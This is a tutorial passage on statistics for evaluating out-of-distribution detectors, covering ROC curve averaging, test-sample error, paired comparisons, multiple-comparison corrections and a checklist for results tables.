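An evaluator with five runs has five ROC curves and usually wants to draw one. Pooling the scores from all the runs to draw a single curve fails, and this small example shows why.

| | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 100% |
| Run 2 | 5, 6 | 7, 8 | 100% |
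| Pooled | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | 75% |

Both networks separate the outliers perfectly, but every score from the second is four units higher, as can happen with energy scores. Pooling counts four of the 16 pairs as errors because it compares run 1's outliers with run 2's ID inputs, which no deployed system would do.

The sound method, known as vertical averaging, keeps the runs apart:

1. Choose a false-alarm rate, such as 1%.
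2. For each run, find the threshold that gives this rate on that run's own ID scores.
3. Read off each run's detection rate at its threshold.
4. Average the detection rates and compute a t-interval from them.
5. Repeat for other false-alarm rates to draw the whole curve.

In the example, the thresholds that give no false alarms are 2 and 6, and the average detection rate is 100%. The area under a vertically averaged curve equals the average of the separate AUROCs, so the plot matches the results table.

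Hogan and Adams (2023), in *On Averaging ROC Curves*, compare this method with pooling and with threshold averaging, which applies one threshold to every curve and averages the two rates separately. They simulated a classifier's scores on an easy dataset and a hard one. At one shared threshold, the false-alarm and detection rates were 12% and 91% on the easy dataset, and 45% and 84% on the hard one. The same scores give three different summary points:

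| Method | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical averaging, at 12% false alarms | 12% | 68% |
| Threshold averaging | 28.5% | 87.5% |
| Pooling | 23% | 89% |

Vertical averaging gives a lower figure because a 12% false-alarm rate on the hard dataset requires a stricter threshold, and only 45% of that dataset's positives score above it. Pooling differs from threshold averaging here only because the easy dataset had twice as many inputs. When every run uses the same test set, the two methods give identical curves, so threshold averaging has the same problem with shifted scores as pooling.

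Hogan and Adams argue that the choice of averaging method should depend on how people will use the classifiers. A developer who recalibrates after every training run should use vertical averaging. One who keeps a fixed threshold for all versions should use threshold averaging, which correctly shows the resulting loss in performance. Common software offers little guidance, since a tutorial for the R package ROCR combines cross-validation results with threshold averaging, while a scikit-learn tutorial uses vertical averaging for the same task.

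Vertical averaging sets each threshold on the test scores. This is fine for drawing a curve but not for evaluating the operating point a system will use. When thresholds are set on calibration data, the false-alarm rate on the test set varies between runs, so the results table should give the mean and spread of both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

### Adding the error from a finite test sample

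Repeated training does not remove the error from a finite test set, because every run normally uses the same one. If the test images happen to be easy, all the runs look too good. The variance of the mean is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_\text{run}^2}{R} + \sigma_\text{test}^2,$$

where $\sigma_\text{run}$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\sigma_\text{test}$ is the standard error due to the test sample. Only the first term shrinks with more runs. Suppose the AUROC is about 90% and runs have a standard deviation of one point. The combined standard errors, in points, are then:

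| Runs | 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD inputs | 10,000 of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

With the small test set, going from five runs to 100 reduces the error by less than a sixth. After five runs, collecting more test inputs is far more useful than adding runs, and usually cheaper.

Close agreement between runs can therefore give false confidence. In *Hybrid Neural World Models*, Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026) trained networks to imitate physics simulators and tested a signal that flags unreliable predictions. In one of 54 settings, the AUROC was below chance, at 0.43 ± 0.02 over three seeds, and they concluded that the failure was not due to a single seed. But each setting had only 80 to 100 test pairs, of which about a quarter counted as errors. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.07 here, so a 95%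 interval for a single network runs from roughly 0.30 to 0.56. If the three runs shared their test pairs, the signal may be no worse than guessing.

The two kinds of error also give different bands around an ROC curve. *Estimating the Operating Characteristics of Ensemble Methods* (2017) shows curves from two random forests, classifiers that combine many randomised decision trees. Both forests had 256 trees and the same settings, and their curves differed only because of the random choices made in building the trees. The paper draws one 95% band for those choices alone and another that also allows for the test sample. Both curves lie inside both bands, so the difference between them is unsurprising. A caption should identify the kind of band plotted.

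With enough runs, the bootstrap can handle both sources of error at once:

1. Draw $R$ runs at random from the $R$ available, with replacement.
2. Draw ID and OOD test inputs with replacement, separately, and use the same drawn inputs for every run.
3. Compute the AUROC, or the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, for each drawn run, and average the results.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

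Drawing different inputs for each run in step 2 would wrongly treat the test-sample error as independent between runs, and the error would then seem to average out.

The bootstrap is too optimistic when there are few runs. The part of the interval due to training has a half-width of about 0.92 standard deviations with three runs, when the t-interval needs 2.48. With ten runs the figures are 0.59 and 0.72. For fewer than about ten runs, it is better to bootstrap only the inputs, keeping all the runs, and combine the result with the t-interval:

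$$\text{half-width} \approx \sqrt{\left(t_{R-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{R}}\right)^2 + \left(1.96\,\sigma_\text{test}\right)^2}.$$

For Ray's detector, a test-sample error of 0.2 points would widen the interval from ±1.06 points to ±1.13, so the number of runs limits precision more than the test sample does. The formula slightly overstates the error because a test sample affects different networks slightly differently, and the standard deviation between runs already includes some of that variation.

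### Comparing two detectors on the same networks

Two post-hoc detectors can run on the same trained networks. Some networks have features that suit both detectors, so the detectors' results tend to rise and fall together. Comparing the detectors within each run removes this shared variation. Here is an invented example with five runs and AUROCs in per cent.

| | Detector X | Detector Y | Y minus X |
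|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 86.2 | 87.3 | 1.1 |
| Run 2 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 0.8 |
| Run 3 | 90.4 | 91.6 | 1.2 |
| Run 4 | 87.5 | 88.6 | 1.1 |
| Run 5 | 91.0 | 91.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 88.8 | 89.8 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 95% interval over runs | 86.3 to 91.3 | 87.4 to 92.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

The paired interval is strong evidence that Y is better on these test inputs. The separate intervals overlap almost completely, so a reader who saw only those would call the result a tie. Treating the ten results as independent would give an interval for the difference of −1.9 to 3.9, which includes zero.

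The paired interval still accounts only for variation from retraining. If the test set has 1,000 inputs of each kind and the difference between the two AUROCs has a test-sample error of 0.44 points, as in an earlier example, the interval that covers both sources of variation is about 0.1 to 1.9 points, which barely excludes zero.

A real difference can be too small to matter. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest asking how often method A beats method B when someone runs both once. They call an improvement meaningful if A could plausibly win at least 75% of the time, and they also require evidence that A wins more than half the time. For normally distributed differences, winning 75% of the time means the average difference is about 0.67 times their standard deviation.

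They tested this rule in simulations based on their five tasks. Comparing a single run of each method missed about 75% of the meaningful improvements and gave a false positive about 10% of the time when there was no improvement. The proposed rule, with 50 runs, missed about 30% and had a false positive rate of about 5%. Requiring the average gain to exceed a fixed amount, typical of published improvements, missed about 90%.

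Comparing detectors by counting wins requires more than a handful of runs. Detector Y won all five runs in the table, but if the two detectors were equally good, one of them would still win all five 6% of the time. Bootstrapping the win count would not show this uncertainty, because resampling five wins always gives five wins.

### Comparing two ways of training

Pairing is much less useful for comparing two training recipes, since a shared seed does little to make their results alike. For example, in *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) trained three versions of an image-classification system on the ImageNet-R renditions, with three seeds each. The system looks at one part of an image after another and decides when to stop.

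The mean accuracies were all between 85.1% and 85.3%. These are the paired 95% intervals, in percentage points. D (extra image detail) and F (blurred edges) are optional parts of the system.

| Comparison | Mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Version with D and F, minus version with D only | +0.10 | −0.62 to 0.82 |
| Full version with early stopping, minus version with D and F | −0.13 | −1.17 to 0.90 |
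| Full version with early stopping, minus version with D only | −0.03 | −1.79 to 1.72 |

The last interval includes differences of up to nearly two points in either direction, so, as Li and colleagues say, it doesn't establish equal performance. Sharing seeds didn't reduce the variation in the differences here either. The differences in the last row had a standard deviation of about 0.71 points, while two unrelated sets of runs with the same spreads would have given about 0.53.

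Three seeds can still reveal a large effect. On a dataset of car models, the full version beat the original system by 2.44 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.60, which gives an interval of 1.0 to 3.9. But the full version had also trained for longer. When both systems got the same extra training in a single-run check, the gap was 0.76 points. An interval can't correct for an unfair comparison, whether the systems differ in training time or in tuning.

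Li and colleagues also compared fixed networks by resampling the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The full version was 0.21 points less accurate than the version with D only, with an interval of −0.40 to −0.02 for the difference. This shows, at most, that one network was slightly worse than another. As they point out, it does not show how much accuracy varies between seeds.

When the runs have no natural pairing, the usual tool is Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal spreads. Canevaro and colleagues use it to highlight every method that doesn't differ significantly from the best. This is better than highlighting only the top score, but with only three runs it favours methods whose scores vary widely. On CIFAR-10 with far outliers, for example, Zhang and colleagues report 93.0 ± 0.1 for KNN and 89.7 ± 1.4 for Mahalanobis. Welch's test gives a p-value just above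 0.05, so Mahalanobis would count as tied with KNN despite scoring more than 3 points lower. If Mahalanobis had scored 89.7 in every run, the difference would have been clearly significant.

Both detectors in that comparison ran on the same three networks, so a paired test was possible. Readers can't run one from a table that gives only each detector's mean and standard deviation.

### Many detectors and many datasets

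The more comparisons an evaluator makes, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result above 5%. Li and colleagues' ImageNet experiment had two comparisons with the full version, and the smaller p-value was 0.032. Doubling it gives 0.064, which is no longer significant.

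Correcting for multiple comparisons widens the intervals greatly when there are few runs. For ten comparisons, the half-width of a Bonferroni interval is 8.1 standard deviations with three runs, 2.5 with five and 1.2 with ten. It is usually better to choose two or three important comparisons before the experiment than to correct for every pair of rows in a table.

Luck also affects which method ranks first, as the simulated papers in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* showed. On Tiny ImageNet, each of the five methods, even plain MSP, had more than a 15% chance of ranking first by area under the precision-recall curve. A researcher can guard against this by shortlisting methods on one set of runs and comparing them on new ones.

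*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* discusses two approaches to comparing methods across several datasets. Demšar recommended tests that treat each dataset as one observation, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods by size. With only five datasets, the smallest two-sided p-value this test can give is 0.0625, so a method that wins on all five still cannot reach the 5% level. Dror and colleagues proposed accepting a method only if it improves significantly on every dataset, after correcting for multiple comparisons. This works better with a few datasets, but the criterion gets harder to satisfy as their number grows.

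Results on a benchmark's different OOD sets are not independent. The six OOD sets for CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD v1.5 all use the same networks and the same 9,000 ID images, so a single problem, such as a network with poor features, may cause bad results on all six. To get an interval for the benchmark average, an evaluator should average over the OOD sets within each run and then compute the t-interval from the run averages. The table should still include the separate results, because the average can be stable across runs even when the result for one kind of outlier varies.

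### Models too costly to retrain

Some models require too much compute to train five times. One ImageNet run by Li and colleagues took about 210 hours of GPU time, so five would take more than 1,000, and large language models require far more. The ImageNet-1K results of Canevaro and colleagues, like most of those in OpenOOD v1.5, come from a single network.

An evaluator with only one trained network can give a test-sample interval and limit the claim to that network, such as "on this network, maximum logit had a higher AUROC than MSP". Fitting the detector on different samples of the training data, repeating its tuning and drawing new calibration sets are still worthwhile, because they take less compute than training another network and show part of the variation. They don't show how the results would change with a new network.

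When only one network has been trained on the full dataset, a smaller version of the task can suggest how much results vary between training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks on ImageNet-200. On near outliers, the standard deviation of AUROC was 0.06 points for MSP and 0.17 for KNN. On the single ImageNet-1K network, MSP leads KNN by about five points. Retraining probably wouldn't change their order, because the variation would have to be many times larger on the full dataset. Maximum logit leads MSP by only 0.4 points. Retraining could reverse that lead if the variation were as large as on CIFAR-10, where the standard deviations were 0.5 points for maximum logit and 0.3 for MSP. ImageNet-200 is an imperfect guide because it has fewer classes and its networks are smaller.

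If the budget allows only two or three full runs, publishing each run's result separately is most useful. A ten-point difference between two runs is already a serious warning, even though a t-interval from two runs is too wide to be useful.

### A checklist for the results table

- State whether the claim is about one trained network or about a method.
- Give the number of training runs, and list what changed between them and what stayed the same.
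- Give the mean, the standard deviation and the 95% interval, and label each one. Never leave a bare "±".
- Show the result of every run, or at least the worst.
- Report detection rates at false-alarm rates chosen before the test, with a separate threshold for each run from its own calibration scores. Include the false-alarm rates that these thresholds gave on the test set.
- Give the number of ID and OOD test inputs, and say whether the interval allows for the test sample.
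- For detectors that ran on the same networks, give the interval for the paired difference.
- Say how many detectors, settings and datasets were in the comparison, and how the analysis corrects for them.
- List each OOD test set separately as well as the average.
- Mark any figure that comes from a single run.
- Publish the score of every test input for every run, with its label, so that others can compute the intervals and comparisons that the table leaves out.
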